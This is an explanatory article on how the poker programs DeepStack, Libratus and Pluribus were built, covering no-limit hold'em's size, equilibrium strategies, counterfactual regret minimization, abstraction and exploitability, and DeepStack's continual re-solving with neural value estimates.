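# DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus: how two university groups reached superhuman poker at almost the same time

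## What game did the programs have to beat, and why was it hard for computers?

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus are computer programs that play no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. DeepStack, from the University of Alberta and partners in Prague, beat a group of professional players in November and December 2016. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, beat four specialists in January 2017. Both programs played the two-player version. Pluribus, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at tables of six in 2019.

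Poker had long been a test problem for artificial intelligence because players cannot see each other's cards. Two university groups passed the two-player test within about two months of each other, using methods they had developed independently. Poker is therefore a good case for studying how large a lead one AI project can gain over another and how long that lead lasts. The answer depends partly on how hard the problem was.

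### A hand of heads-up no-limit hold'em

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is the two-player ("heads-up") version of hold'em in which a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips ("no-limit"). The players compete over a long series of hands, each of which runs from the forced bets to the award of the pot. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) sets out the rules that the research groups used.

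Each hand starts with two forced bets. The player in the dealer position puts the small blind into the pot, and the opponent puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player then receives two cards that the opponent cannot see, and a round of betting follows. Next, three public cards go face up on the table for both players to use, and the players bet again. A third round of betting follows the fourth public card, and the last round follows the fifth. Players call the four rounds the pre-flop, the flop, the turn and the river.

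On their turn, a player can fold, which ends the hand and gives the pot to the opponent, call, which means matching the opponent's bet, or raise, which means matching it and adding more. Calling when there is no bet to match is known as checking. A raise can be any whole number of chips that is at least as large as the last bet of the round or the big blind, though a player may always go all-in by betting everything. If nobody folds, both players show their cards after the fourth round, and the pot goes to whoever can make the better five-card combination from their own two cards and the five public ones.

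The players then swap positions, because the two are unequal. The dealer acts first in the opening round but second in the three later ones, after seeing what the opponent does.

In the research version, the big blind is 100 chips and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. In an ordinary cash game, a player who had just won a large pot would have more to bet with in the next hand. Resetting the stacks removes that effect and makes every hand a sample of the same game, so the results are much easier to analyze statistically. The stacks are also large by human standards, since people usually consider 100 big blinds a normal stack, according to Johanson (2013) in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*.

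Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind won per hand, or mbb per hand. A player who folds every hand at once loses 1,000 mbb when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small blind, an average of 750 mbb per hand. Professionals regard 50 mbb per hand as a sizable margin, which is $5 a hand when the big blind is $100. Poker players usually count big blinds won per 100 hands, and one big blind per 100 hands equals 10 mbb per hand.

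In limit hold'em, a simpler relative of the game, every bet has a fixed size and the rules cap the number of raises. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, calculated that the dealer's seat alone is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand in limit hold'em. That is well above the margin that professionals consider sizable, so a match in which the players did not alternate seats would reveal little about their skill.

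### How large the game is

A decision point is everything a player can see when acting: their own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Johanson counted the exact number of decision points in the versions of hold'em played at the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a yearly contest between poker programs entered by research groups and independent programmers. He also worked out how much memory a standard solving method would need.

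| Version (two players) | Decision points | After merging equivalent suits | Memory to solve it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-bet | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | 1.38 × 10¹³ | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, 2009: big blind $2, stacks $400 | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ | 6.00 × 10⁴⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ yottabytes |
| No-limit, from 2010: big blind $100, stacks $20,000 | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ | 2.76 × 10¹⁶⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹³⁸ yottabytes |

The usual rough figures are 10¹⁶⁰ decision points for no-limit and 10¹⁴ for the fixed-bet game. Published sizes for the same game differ slightly because some researchers merge situations that are identical except for swapped suits.

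The middle row of the table shows that much of the 10¹⁶⁰ figure comes from small differences in bet size, such as betting $101 instead of $100. The 2009 game and its successor both have stacks of 200 big blinds, and a good player would play them in nearly the same way. The 2010 change only divided each stack into 20,000 units instead of 400, but this allowed far more bet sizes and raised the number of decision points by more than a hundred orders of magnitude. Even the 2009 version is far too large to solve exactly, since doing so would take more than 10²⁴ yottabytes, each about a trillion terabytes.

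### Why hidden cards change the problem

Go has roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points, and a program had already beaten top human players, so poker's size alone does not explain why it was hard for computers. In Go, as in chess and checkers, both players see the whole board, so a program can look ahead from the current position and ignore how it came about.

This is not possible in poker, because the value of a bet depends on the cards the opponent holds. The only evidence about those cards is how the opponent has played, and the opponent was partly responding to the first player's own bets and what they seemed to reveal. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's paper on Libratus, adds that the value of an action also depends on how often the player takes it. A bluff is a bet with weak cards that aims to make the opponent fold. The same bluff with the same cards works for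 a player who seldom bluffs but fails for one who always does.

The basic tool for reasoning about hidden cards is the range, which is the probability of each pair of private cards that a player could hold, given how they have played so far. At the start, all 1,326 possible pairs are equally likely, except those containing a card the observer can see, which are impossible. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, use Bayes' rule to update the range after each action. The rule multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the player would have taken that action with that pair, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. For example, if two pairs are equally likely, and the player would always raise with the first but only one time in four with the second, then after a raise the first pair is four times as likely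 as the second.

This calculation is exact, but only for someone who knows the opponent's strategy. Against a human being nobody does.

### A strategy that cannot lose on average

Game theory offers a way to play well without that knowledge. A strategy here gives the probability of each possible action at every decision point. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own.

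Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, meaning one player wins whatever the other loses. As a result, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average in the long run, whatever the opponent does. Suppose that when both players follow the equilibrium, the dealer wins an average of v per hand and the opponent loses v. By the definition of equilibrium, the opponent cannot reduce that loss by changing strategy, so a dealer who follows the equilibrium strategy wins at least v on average against anyone. By the same reasoning, an equilibrium player in the other seat loses at most v on average. The players alternate seats, so the two amounts cancel over each pair of hands.

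The guarantee is defensive. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can still lose over an evening through bad luck. The player also doesn't look for a particular opponent's weaknesses, and profits only from mistakes the opponent makes unprompted.

Such a strategy has to bluff at calculated rates. In a simple example, the pot holds $100 in the last round of betting, and one player bets $100 with either unbeatable cards or worthless ones. The opponent has something in between and must pay $100 to call, for a chance to win $200. If exactly one bet in three is a bluff, then out of three calls the opponent wins $200 once and loses $100 twice, so calling earns nothing on average. If the player bluffs more often than this, the opponent can profit by always calling. With fewer bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time, and the unbeatable cards earn nothing beyond what was already in the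 pot.

The opponent must also call at the right rate. A $100 bluff risks $100 to win the $100 in the pot, so the opponent must call half of the time. If the opponent calls less often, every worthless hand becomes a profitable bluff. Both rates depend on the size of the bet. For a bet of B into a pot of P, the share of bluffs is B / (P + 2B) and the calling rate is P / (P + B). Real poker is much more complicated, but it requires the same kind of balance. The problem predates computers capable of tackling it. Bowling and colleagues recall that Émile Borel and John von Neumann did their founding work in game theory partly to find a mathematical rationale for bluffing.

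A strategy's exploitability is how much more it loses to its worst possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. Lisý and Bowling calculate it for a player who always calls. That player's worst opponent checks until all five public cards are out, then goes all-in whenever the chance of winning is above one half. This happens on half of the hands, and the all-in bet wins three times out of four. The opponent's net gain averages a quarter of a stack, or 50 big blinds, per hand. That is 50,000 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand, compared with 750 mbb for a player who always folds.

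### Counterfactual regret minimization

The equilibrium in Rock-Paper-Scissors is obviously to play each move a third of the time, but researchers need an algorithm to find one for poker. By the time of these matches, the most widely used was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), introduced in 2007. A program using CFR plays against itself many times and shifts probability towards actions that would have worked out better earlier. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) teaches the central idea with Rock-Paper-Scissors.

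Suppose each player stakes a dollar, the program plays Rock and the opponent plays Paper. The program loses its dollar. Paper would have tied, and Scissors would have won a dollar. The regret for an action is what it would have earned minus what the chosen action earned. That is 0 − (−1) = 1 for Paper, 1 − (−1) = 2 for Scissors, and 0 for Rock. The program then sets the probability of each action in proportion to its regret, so in the next round it plays Paper with probability one third, Scissors with probability two thirds, and never Rock.

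Regrets accumulate from round to round. Suppose the program next plays Scissors against Rock and loses again. The regrets for this round are 1 for Rock, 2 for Paper and 0 for Scissors. Adding them to the earlier regrets gives totals of 1, 3 and 2, so in the third round the program plays Rock with probability one sixth, Paper with probability one half and Scissors with probability one third. An action with a negative total gets zero probability. If no total is positive, the program picks an action at random.

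The program also adds each round's strategy to a running sum, and at the end it divides the sum by the number of rounds. This average is the useful output, because the strategy changes sharply from round to round and an opponent who could predict it could exploit it. After the first round above, for example, the program plays Scissors two times in three, so the opponent should play Rock. When both players in a two-player zero-sum game learn this way, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

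Poker is harder than Rock, Paper, Scissors because a hand contains a sequence of decisions. A program could in principle treat each complete rulebook as a single move, like Rock, and keep a regret for it, but there are far too many rulebooks. Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards and 288 decision points, has more than 10⁸⁶ of them, even without counting those that randomize. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced CFR to solve this problem in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR keeps a separate set of regrets at every decision point and updates each set on its own.

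To do so, it needs to measure what an action is worth in the middle of a hand. It uses the counterfactual value, which is what a player can expect from a situation with given private cards, supposing the player had played to reach it. The regret for an action is the value of always taking it at that point minus the value of the current strategy there. The method weights this difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point. It leaves the player's own earlier choices out of the weight because otherwise the program would learn nothing about situations that its current strategy avoids.

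Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's average regret for the whole game cannot exceed the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, so a player can limit the total by reducing each one. With the proportional rule from Rock-Paper-Scissors, the upper limit on average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. Once both players' average regret is below a small amount ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the pair of average strategies.

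In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues declared the fixed-bet game essentially solved. They had run a faster variant of CFR on 200 computers for 68.5 days, using compression to keep storage to about 11 terabytes. The resulting program, Cepheus, had an exploitability of just under 1 mbb per hand. The group based its claim on a calculation that, at 1 mbb per hand, an opponent who played the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a one in twenty chance of finishing behind. Nobody could do the same for no-limit because the game was too large, as the table of sizes shows.

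### Abstraction, and what it throws away

So the game was shrunk into an abstraction, a smaller version that groups similar cards and allows only some bet sizes. For no-limit hold'em, this meant reducing 10¹⁶⁰ situations to something like 10¹⁴. Researchers ran CFR on the abstraction in advance, and their programs looked up the answers while playing the full game. Ganzfried and Sandholm still described this as the leading approach in 2015, in *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games*.

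Some hands can be merged without losing any information. Before any public cards appear, for example, the two and six of spades are worth exactly as much as the two and six of hearts (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Merging such equivalent hands cuts the 1,326 starting pairs to 169. By the last round, though, about 2.4 billion distinct combinations of private and public cards remain even after this merging. To shrink the game further, a designer has to group hands that are only similar, such as a flush (five cards of one suit) with a king at the top and a flush with a queen. The difference usually doesn't matter, but between very strong players it can decide a large pot.

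To decide which holdings to group in the fixed-bet game, Zinkevich and colleagues ranked them by the average of the squared chance of winning. They cut the ranking into ten groups of equal size, then repeated the division within each group in every later round. Squaring favours holdings that will later become clearly strong or clearly weak. For example, a holding with equal chances of becoming a certain win or a certain loss scores 0.5, while one that stays at even odds to the end scores 0.25, although both win half the time. The first is better to have because the player will know later whether to put money in.

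Bets need the same treatment. A typical abstraction might allow a player to fold, call, bet the size of the pot or a few other fractions of it, or go all-in. A human opponent can also bet amounts that aren't on that list. These are called off-tree bets, and the program needs a rule for translating them into bets it has a response for. The obvious rule is to round to the nearest size. This does no harm when $101 is treated as $100, but Brown and Sandholm point out that the right response to $150 is likely to differ considerably from the right response to either $100 or $200.

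In the earlier toy case, with $100 in the pot, the correct calling rate against a $150 bet is 100/250, or 40 percent. A program that rounds the bet down to $100 will call half of the time, which is too often, so the opponent should bet $150 with strong cards and never bluff at that size. A program that rounds up to $200 will call only a third of the time. A $150 bluff then wins $100 two times in three and loses $150 the third time, for an average profit of almost $17 with any two cards. The error also persists into later rounds, because the program keeps looking up answers for a pot of the wrong size.

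Researchers knew about this weakness years before the matches against DeepStack and Libratus. In *Probabilistic state translation in extensive games with large action sets* (2009), Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron showed that rounding to the closest bet can make a program very easy to exploit. They proposed choosing at random between nearby sizes, weighted by similarity. Ganzfried and Sandholm later objected, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, that the existing rules for translating bets were heuristics without theoretical justification.

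Adding more bet sizes to the abstraction is the natural remedy, but each addition multiplies the number of betting sequences the program has to solve. Choosing the few sizes that matter is also hard. *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2015) explains that it is difficult to know which bets to include without solving the game, which is too large to solve until most of the bets have been left out.

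### The best programs of 2015 and 2016

The three leading no-limit programs in the 2016 competition all used abstraction. Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 won. Eric Jackson's Slumbot lost to it by about 12 mbb per hand, and Act1, from the team Unfold Poker, lost by an average of about 17 mbb per hand against the other two. Such small margins could suggest that the programs were all approaching perfect play.

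The programs were nowhere near unexploitable. Computers of the time could not calculate a no-limit program's exact exploitability, so Lisý and Bowling built an opponent, called local best response (LBR), to establish a minimum. LBR has full access to the probabilities with which the program under test chooses its actions, so it can track the program's range exactly. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, on the crude assumption that all betting stops afterwards unless the program folds at once. Because LBR plays legal poker, the worst possible opponent must win at least as much as it does, so its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

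They ran LBR against Slumbot, Act1 and two older programs from Alberta. All four were exploitable for more than 3,000 mbb per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Even when LBR could only fold or call, it won about 400 to 1,050 mbb per hand.

Much of this came from grouping cards. When LBR used only bet sizes already in the Alberta programs' abstractions, so that no rounding was needed, it still won more than 4,700 mbb per hand from each. Lisý and Bowling also tested a huge program that kept every card distinct, playing with stacks of 100 big blinds, but its abstraction included only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Against an opponent limited to the same four actions, it was exploitable for only 90 mbb per hand. When LBR could bet other amounts, it won about 2,400 mbb per hand, and random rounding reduced that only to about 2,000. With a fixed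 amount of memory, a designer could represent either the cards or the bets in detail, and the program lost heavily because of whichever was simplified.

LBR reads the program's probabilities directly, which no human opponent can do, and thousands of mbb per hand is far more than any professional was going to win. The competition's winner was not among the programs tested, though Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable. Both researchers also belonged to the DeepStack team, which was building an alternative to abstraction. Still, the figures are valid lower bounds on the tested programs' exploitability, and fixed-bet poker had already shown that a good match record proves little about exploitability. Alberta's 2009 fixed-bet program lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 one had, but its exploitability was higher, at 441 mbb per hand compared with 267.

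Human players could also win without LBR. In 2015 a team of professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb per hand, nearly twice the margin that professionals regard as sizable.

The one known way to supplement abstraction was to have a program solve the end of a hand afresh during play, in more detail than the advance computation allowed. Ganzfried and Sandholm found that this can help, but that in some games it produces highly exploitable strategies. Because information is hidden, the best way to play the end of a hand depends on what the player would have done in situations that never arose, so a program cannot safely solve the ending in isolation. In December 2016, the month DeepStack finished its matches against professionals, Lisý and Bowling wrote that a close approximation of equilibrium in the full game would probably take "a substantial paradigm shift".

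## How does DeepStack work?

DeepStack computes a new strategy every time it has to act. It looks a short way ahead from the current situation and estimates the value of whatever lies beyond. Chess programs have worked this way since the 1950s, but nobody had a sound way to do it in poker, because a program cannot work out how to play the rest of a hand from that part alone. The Carnegie Mellon team that built Libratus had to solve the same problem.

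### Why a program cannot solve part of a hand on its own

A subgame is the rest of a hand from a point that both players can see, including every combination of private cards they might hold. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a coin-toss game to show why the best play in a subgame can depend on parts of the game outside it.

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only its owner sees the result. The owner can sell the coin or play on. Selling earns the owner 50 cents if the coin shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails. If the owner plays on, a second player guesses how the coin landed. A correct guess costs the owner $1, and a wrong guess earns the owner $1. The subgame starts when the owner plays on, and the problem is how the second player should guess.

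If the guesser always says heads, the owner sells when the coin shows heads, plays when it shows tails, and makes 75 cents on average. If the guesser always says tails, the owner does the opposite and makes 25 cents. The guesser's best strategy is to say heads 25 percent of the time and tails 75 percent. Playing then earns the owner an average of 50 cents with heads and loses 50 cents with tails, the same as selling in each case. The owner's overall average is zero, and the guesser can't push it lower because an owner who always sells also averages zero.

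If the selling prices are swapped, so that selling tails earns 50 cents and selling heads loses 50, the guessing part of the game stays the same, but the guesser should now say heads 75 percent of the time. The right guess depends on what the other player could have earned by selling, even though no sale took place. Similarly, the right response to a large bet in poker depends on what the opponent could have earned with each possible holding by checking or betting less.

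The obvious shortcut is to assume that the opponent has been following a known strategy, work out the opponent's range from it, and solve the subgame for that range. Researchers call this unsafe subgame solving, and it can fail because the opponent can change strategy before the subgame begins. In Brown and Sandholm's example, the owner's known strategy is to play three quarters of the time with heads and half of the time with tails. When the owner plays, the coin therefore shows heads 60 percent of the time, and the best response to that fixed range is to say heads every time. Against that response, an owner who sells every heads and plays every tails makes 75 cents on average.

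The guesser would have done better to keep the old strategy, even though it was poor. Under that strategy, the guesser said heads half of the time, said tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeited, giving the owner $1. The owner could make only 50 cents on average against it.

*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) shows that the same failure can occur even when the starting strategy is perfect. If one player in Rock-Paper-Scissors chooses first, hides the choice, and picks each move a third of the time, as an equilibrium requires, every reply earns zero on average. A program that solves only the reply might therefore choose Rock every time, and it would lose every round to an opponent who switched to Paper.

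### Paying the opponent to stay out

Burch, Johanson and Bowling, all at Alberta, also published a remedy at a conference in 2014. It requires knowing, for each holding the opponent might have, the most the opponent could earn with it in the subgame against the program's existing strategy. This number is a counterfactual value, like those that CFR uses.

The program then adds a choice at the start of the subgame. For each holding, the opponent can take that number as a fixed payment and stop, or refuse it and play on. The program solves this enlarged game, for example with CFR. It uses its own strategy from the solution in the real hand and discards the opponent's strategy, including the choices about payments.

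This is safe because the enlarged game is worth exactly as much to the opponent as the payments combined. It is worth at least that much because the opponent can always take the payments. It cannot be worth more because the program could repeat its old strategy, against which the opponent can't earn more than the payment with any holding. In an equilibrium of the enlarged game, then, the opponent can't gain by playing on with any holding. Otherwise, the opponent could play on with that holding, take the payments with all the others, and earn more than the total. The new strategy therefore limits the opponent to the old value or less with every holding, so the program is no more exploitable than before.

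In the coin game, the payments are zero for heads and 50 cents for tails, because that is what the owner gets by playing on against the old strategy. If the guesser always says heads, the owner takes the payment of zero with heads and plays on with tails to win $1. The owner then averages 50 cents, compared with 25 cents from the payments alone, so the solver rejects that strategy. A guesser who never forfeits can keep the owner from getting more than the payment with either side of the coin by saying heads between 50 and 75 percent of the time. In Rock-Paper-Scissors all three payments are zero, and only an even mixture keeps Rock, Paper and Scissors from earning more than that.

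The method guarantees only that the new strategy is no worse than the old one. Brown and Sandholm point out that the old strategy is also a valid solution, so the guesser might keep forfeiting a quarter of the time. The method was originally meant largely to save memory. A complete strategy for fixed-bet hold'em would take up more than 200 terabytes. Burch and colleagues calculated that they could solve the game in under 16 gigabytes by discarding the strategies for subgames and recomputing them when needed, but this would still have taken too long.

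They tested the idea on Leduc hold'em, a six-card toy game. Starting from an almost exact equilibrium, they discarded the strategy for the second betting round and rebuilt it. With the payments, exploitability fell towards zero as the solver ran longer. Without them, it levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. In another test, they started with a strategy that did not distinguish between some of the cards and was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. Safe re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving left it at 0.39. The unsafe version did slightly better in direct play against the original strategy, by about 0.004 chips per hand, so head-to-head results would have favoured the wrong method.

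The difference is also large in no-limit hold'em. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) describes a test on about 2,000 last-round situations, using an improved version of Nyx, the program that came second in the 2014 competition. The test measured how much each method improved on the old strategy when the opponent held the cards that the method handled worst. On a scale where a big blind is 100, unsafe solving averaged −518, the Alberta method +9, and max-margin, a variant that Moravčík, Schmid and others had designed to maximize this number, +101. Max-margin was built to repair weak strategies late in a hand, but for DeepStack the team used a modified form of the Alberta method because it did better in early tests.

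### Solving again at every decision

Re-solving still needs an existing strategy to supply the payments, and DeepStack was meant to work without one for the whole game. It therefore uses continual re-solving. At each decision, the program solves the current subgame, chooses an action, and discards the strategy. It keeps two lists of numbers throughout the hand, and these contain everything it needs for the next solve.

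DeepStack keeps two lists. One is its own range, and the other contains the opponent's counterfactual value for each pair of private cards the opponent could hold. At the start of a hand, all of DeepStack's possible pairs are equally likely, and each of the opponent's values is an estimate of how much being dealt that pair is worth.

DeepStack's opponent cannot see its two cards, so the program has to work out what it would do with every two-card hand it might hold, not just the one it has. Otherwise it could not calculate how much its bets reveal, or whether its possible hands include enough strong ones to make its bluffs believable.

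Moravčík and colleagues give a rule for updating the lists after each kind of event. When DeepStack acts, it replaces the opponent's values with those it computed for the chosen action and updates its own range by Bayes' rule. When a public card appears, it takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solve and sets the probability of any two-card hand containing the card to zero in its own range. When the opponent acts, it leaves both lists unchanged.

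DeepStack leaves both lists unchanged when the opponent bets. Its own range depends only on its own actions and the public cards, so the opponent's bet can't alter it. The stored values are what each of the opponent's possible hands could earn with its best action, so whatever the opponent actually does is worth that much or less. DeepStack can safely offer the same values as payoffs after the bet, because an opponent held to them gains nothing by having bet.

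This looser limit can even help, as it does in the coin game. Before choosing whether to sell or play, an owner with heads can count on 50 cents by selling, and an owner with tails can count on 50 cents by playing against the old guessing strategy. If the guesser offers these amounts as payments, guessing heads anywhere from 25 to 75 percent of the time is acceptable. That range includes the ideal strategy of 25 percent, which the stricter payment of zero for heads had ruled out.

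This is also why DeepStack never has to round an opponent's bet or store a response to an off-tree bet. The payments it already has cover a bet of any size, and the new solve starts with the actual pot and amount to call.

Schmid acknowledges that the stored values are calculated using only a few bet sizes. If a missing size would have been much better for the opponent, the stored value for that holding will be too low, and DeepStack will set itself a limit it cannot meet. An unusual bet can still do some damage this way, but DeepStack uses the correct pot size both when the bet is made and in later rounds.

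DeepStack rebuilds a range for the opponent during each solve instead of storing one between decisions. It can do this because, in the enlarged game, the simulated opponent plays on only with hands that earn more than their payments. DeepStack also doesn't study its opponents. It picks actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation but not on the opponent.

### Replacing the rest of the hand with an estimate

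On the last two rounds, a program can re-solve to the end of the hand, but earlier rounds have too many possible continuations. Chess programs stop after some number of moves and score the resulting position, and DeepStack's designers wanted to do the same.

A chess position has one value, but a poker situation has a value for each pair of private cards. Those values depend on both players' ranges, and a small shift in a range can turn a good holding into a bad one. Schmid illustrates this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. Suppose the first player secretly chooses Rock 20 percent of the time, Paper 20 percent and Scissors 60 percent. The second player's best reply is Rock, so the first player's hidden Rock is worth 0, Paper 1 and Scissors −1. If the probabilities are instead 40, 30 and 30 percent, the best reply is Paper and the three values become −1, 0 and 1.

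This rules out a fixed table of values, because every round of CFR changes both players' strategies and therefore the ranges they have at the edge of the lookahead. DeepStack needs new values every round, thousands of times for a single decision. To estimate them, the team trained neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas, on millions of solved examples. The trained networks could then estimate values for situations that weren't among the examples.

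DeepStack uses one network for the start of the flop and another for the start of the turn. Each network takes in the size of the pot as a share of the players' stacks, the public cards, and both players' ranges. It outputs the counterfactual values of every possible holding for both players, as fractions of the pot. Each network has seven hidden layers of 500 units. To make the task easier, the program sorts the holdings into 1,000 groups of similar strength and potential, and gives the network the probability of each group.

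A last step makes the outputs consistent with a zero-sum game. Each player's average result is the average of their values, weighted by the probabilities in their range. The two players' averages should add up to zero, but they may not. If they are +0.10 of the pot for one player and −0.06 for the other, the total is 0.04. The program subtracts half of that, 0.02, from every value on both sides, which changes the averages to +0.08 and −0.08. The team built this correction into the network, so the training took account of it.

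The training examples came from random situations rather than human games. Michael Bowling, who led the project, said in the *Media Release* from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) that "each situation itself is a mini poker game". To vary the ranges, the team ranked the possible holdings by strength, split the total probability at random between the weaker and stronger halves, and repeated the split within each half until every holding had a probability. Many of the resulting ranges would never occur between sensible players, but they were useful because CFR goes through many poor strategies before reaching a good one, and the network has to give reasonable values for those too.

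The team trained the turn network first. To create its training examples, they solved 10 million random turn situations to the end of the hand, allowing only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. This took more than 175 core-years, or about ten days on 6,144 processor cores. They then solved 1 million flop situations, which took much less computing because the calculation could stop at the turn and use the finished turn network from there. The flop examples took half a GPU-year on a cluster of 20 graphics cards. Training each network took about two days on a single card.

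A third, auxiliary network speeds up play before the flop. Checking all 22,100 possible flops at every step of a calculation would be slow, so the team trained this network to predict the flop network's average output across them.

The networks were good but not exact. On situations held out from training, Moravčík and colleagues measured an average error of 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network, using a measure that limits the influence of large errors. The flop network's error on its training examples was only 0.008, which suggests that 1 million examples were too few and that the network had partly memorized them. The figures may overstate the errors, because many situations have several equilibria with different values, and a network that predicted the values of a different equilibrium would be counted as wrong.

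### What the theorem guarantees

The team proved that this combination of re-solving and estimated values can come as close as one likes to an equilibrium. Suppose the network's values are wrong by less than ε, and the program runs T rounds of CFR each time it re-solves. Theorem 1 states that the exploitability of the resulting strategy is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The left-hand term is the price of errors in the network, and running the solver for longer does nothing to reduce it. The right-hand term is the price of stopping the solver early, and it shrinks at the same rate as the limit for CFR itself.

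A more detailed version of the theorem shows that errors add up over a hand but don't multiply. After d re-solves, the limit is (d + 1)k/√T + (2d + 1)jε, where k and j are again constants. With four re-solves, for example, it is 5k/√T + 9jε.

Schmid saw the predicted pattern in Leduc hold'em and a small pursuit game, where exploitability can be calculated exactly. Longer searches reduced the strategy's exploitability until it reached a floor, and more accurate values at the edge of the lookahead lowered that floor.

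The theorem is of little use as a measurement for hold'em. In the proof, the constant in front of 1/√T is proportional to the number of decision points in the lookahead. With about 10 million decision points and 1,000 rounds of CFR, the formula gives a limit hundreds of thousands of times larger than the most a player could win or lose in a hand. Guarantees for CFR are usually very loose, and in practice it does much better. The theorem does establish that the method lacks the kind of built-in flaw that ruins unsafe solving, so better networks and more computing will eventually improve its play.

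The version of DeepStack that played the professionals did not meet the theorem's conditions. Looking four actions ahead with every legal bet would still leave up to 10¹⁷ decision points at the start of a hand. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, going all-in and two or three other bet sizes, which reduces the number to about 10⁷. According to the paper, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies with this restriction.

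The team chose the bet sizes by experiment. It solved 100 random last-round situations with various sets of bets and compared the values with those from a longer calculation that used all nine betting options under study. Every set in the table also includes folding, calling and going all-in.

| Other bets allowed | Size of the tree | Absolute error in values (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 100,000 | 58.2 |
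| The pot | 61,000 | 25.5 |
| Twice the pot | 48,000 | 64.8 |
| Half the pot, the pot | 126,000 | 41.4 |
| Half the pot, the pot, twice the pot | 360,000 | 21.0 |
| Eight sizes, from the minimum to ten times the pot | 555,000 | 18.1 |

A single pot-sized bet does nearly as well as eight bet sizes, with a game tree about a ninth as large. Adding only the half-pot bet makes the values less accurate. The comparison covers only the last round, where DeepStack uses no neural network, and it can't detect errors caused by omitting bet sizes that the reference calculation also omitted.

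DeepStack departs from the theorem in three other ways:

- The proof requires the payments to reflect what a perfect opponent could earn. DeepStack uses the values from its own self-play, which are slightly lower. In smaller games this usually gave less exploitable strategies, possibly because inexact solving gives a little away at each step and the lower values compensate for it.
- For its first action in a round, DeepStack starts the calculation from an estimate of the opponent's range, to save time. When it is first to act, it forces the opponent in the calculation to play on with a holding drawn from that estimate 90 percent of the time. If the estimate is wrong, the safety argument no longer holds.
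- When it acts on the turn, it groups similar holdings together for the river part of the calculation.

Lindemann, in *Artificial Intelligence System Wins at Poker*, quotes Bowling as saying that DeepStack "avoids doing any abstraction". That is true of the current decision, for which the program always uses the exact cards, pot and bet. But it groups cards inside its networks and limits the bets in its lookahead, and both ideas come from abstraction. However, an error in a distant part of the lookahead only makes an estimate less accurate, and the program recalculates when play reaches that point. The evidence for DeepStack as it actually played therefore comes from tests, including local best response, which could not make a profit against it.

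DeepStack needed only one NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1080, a graphics card sold for gaming computers, to play. Each re-solve took under five seconds according to the paper's main text, but the match timings are slightly longer for some rounds, averaging 5.9 seconds on the flop and 5.5 on the turn. Over all rounds, DeepStack averaged 3 seconds per action and the professionals about 15, though some of them were playing several games at once. Nearly all the computation had been done earlier, to solve the training examples.

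The method suits poker particularly well because every bet is public and there are only 1,326 possible pairs of private cards, few enough for a program to reason about all of them at once. Schmid notes that some games have far too many hidden possibilities for this, and that the method also needs a complete description of the rules in order to search. Within those limits it is fairly general. *Student of Games* (2021), a later algorithm for games with and without hidden information, builds on the same re-solving technique.

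### One hand from start to finish

An invented hand shows how DeepStack's parts work together. The blinds are 50 and 100 chips, each player has 20,000, and DeepStack is the dealer and holds the ace and nine of spades.

Before the flop, DeepStack acts first. Its range gives equal weight to all 1,326 possible two-card hands, and it uses the list of opponent values computed in advance for the start of a hand. It considers folding, calling, raising to 200, raising to 300 and going all-in. The solver runs 1,000 rounds of CFR. For the first 980, it uses the auxiliary network to estimate what happens after the betting. It leaves these rounds out of the final average because early strategies tend to be poor. For the last 20, it checks all 22,100 possible flops, since it will need the opponent's values for whichever one appears.

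The result is a probability for each action with every pair of cards. DeepStack looks up the probabilities for its ace and nine, uses them to pick an action at random, and raises to 300. It then replaces the opponent's values with those for a raise to 300 and shifts its own range towards the pairs with which it would raise most often. It also saves the solution, because the same opening situation will come up again. Because DeepStack could reuse so many saved solutions, its decisions before the flop took only 0.2 seconds on average.

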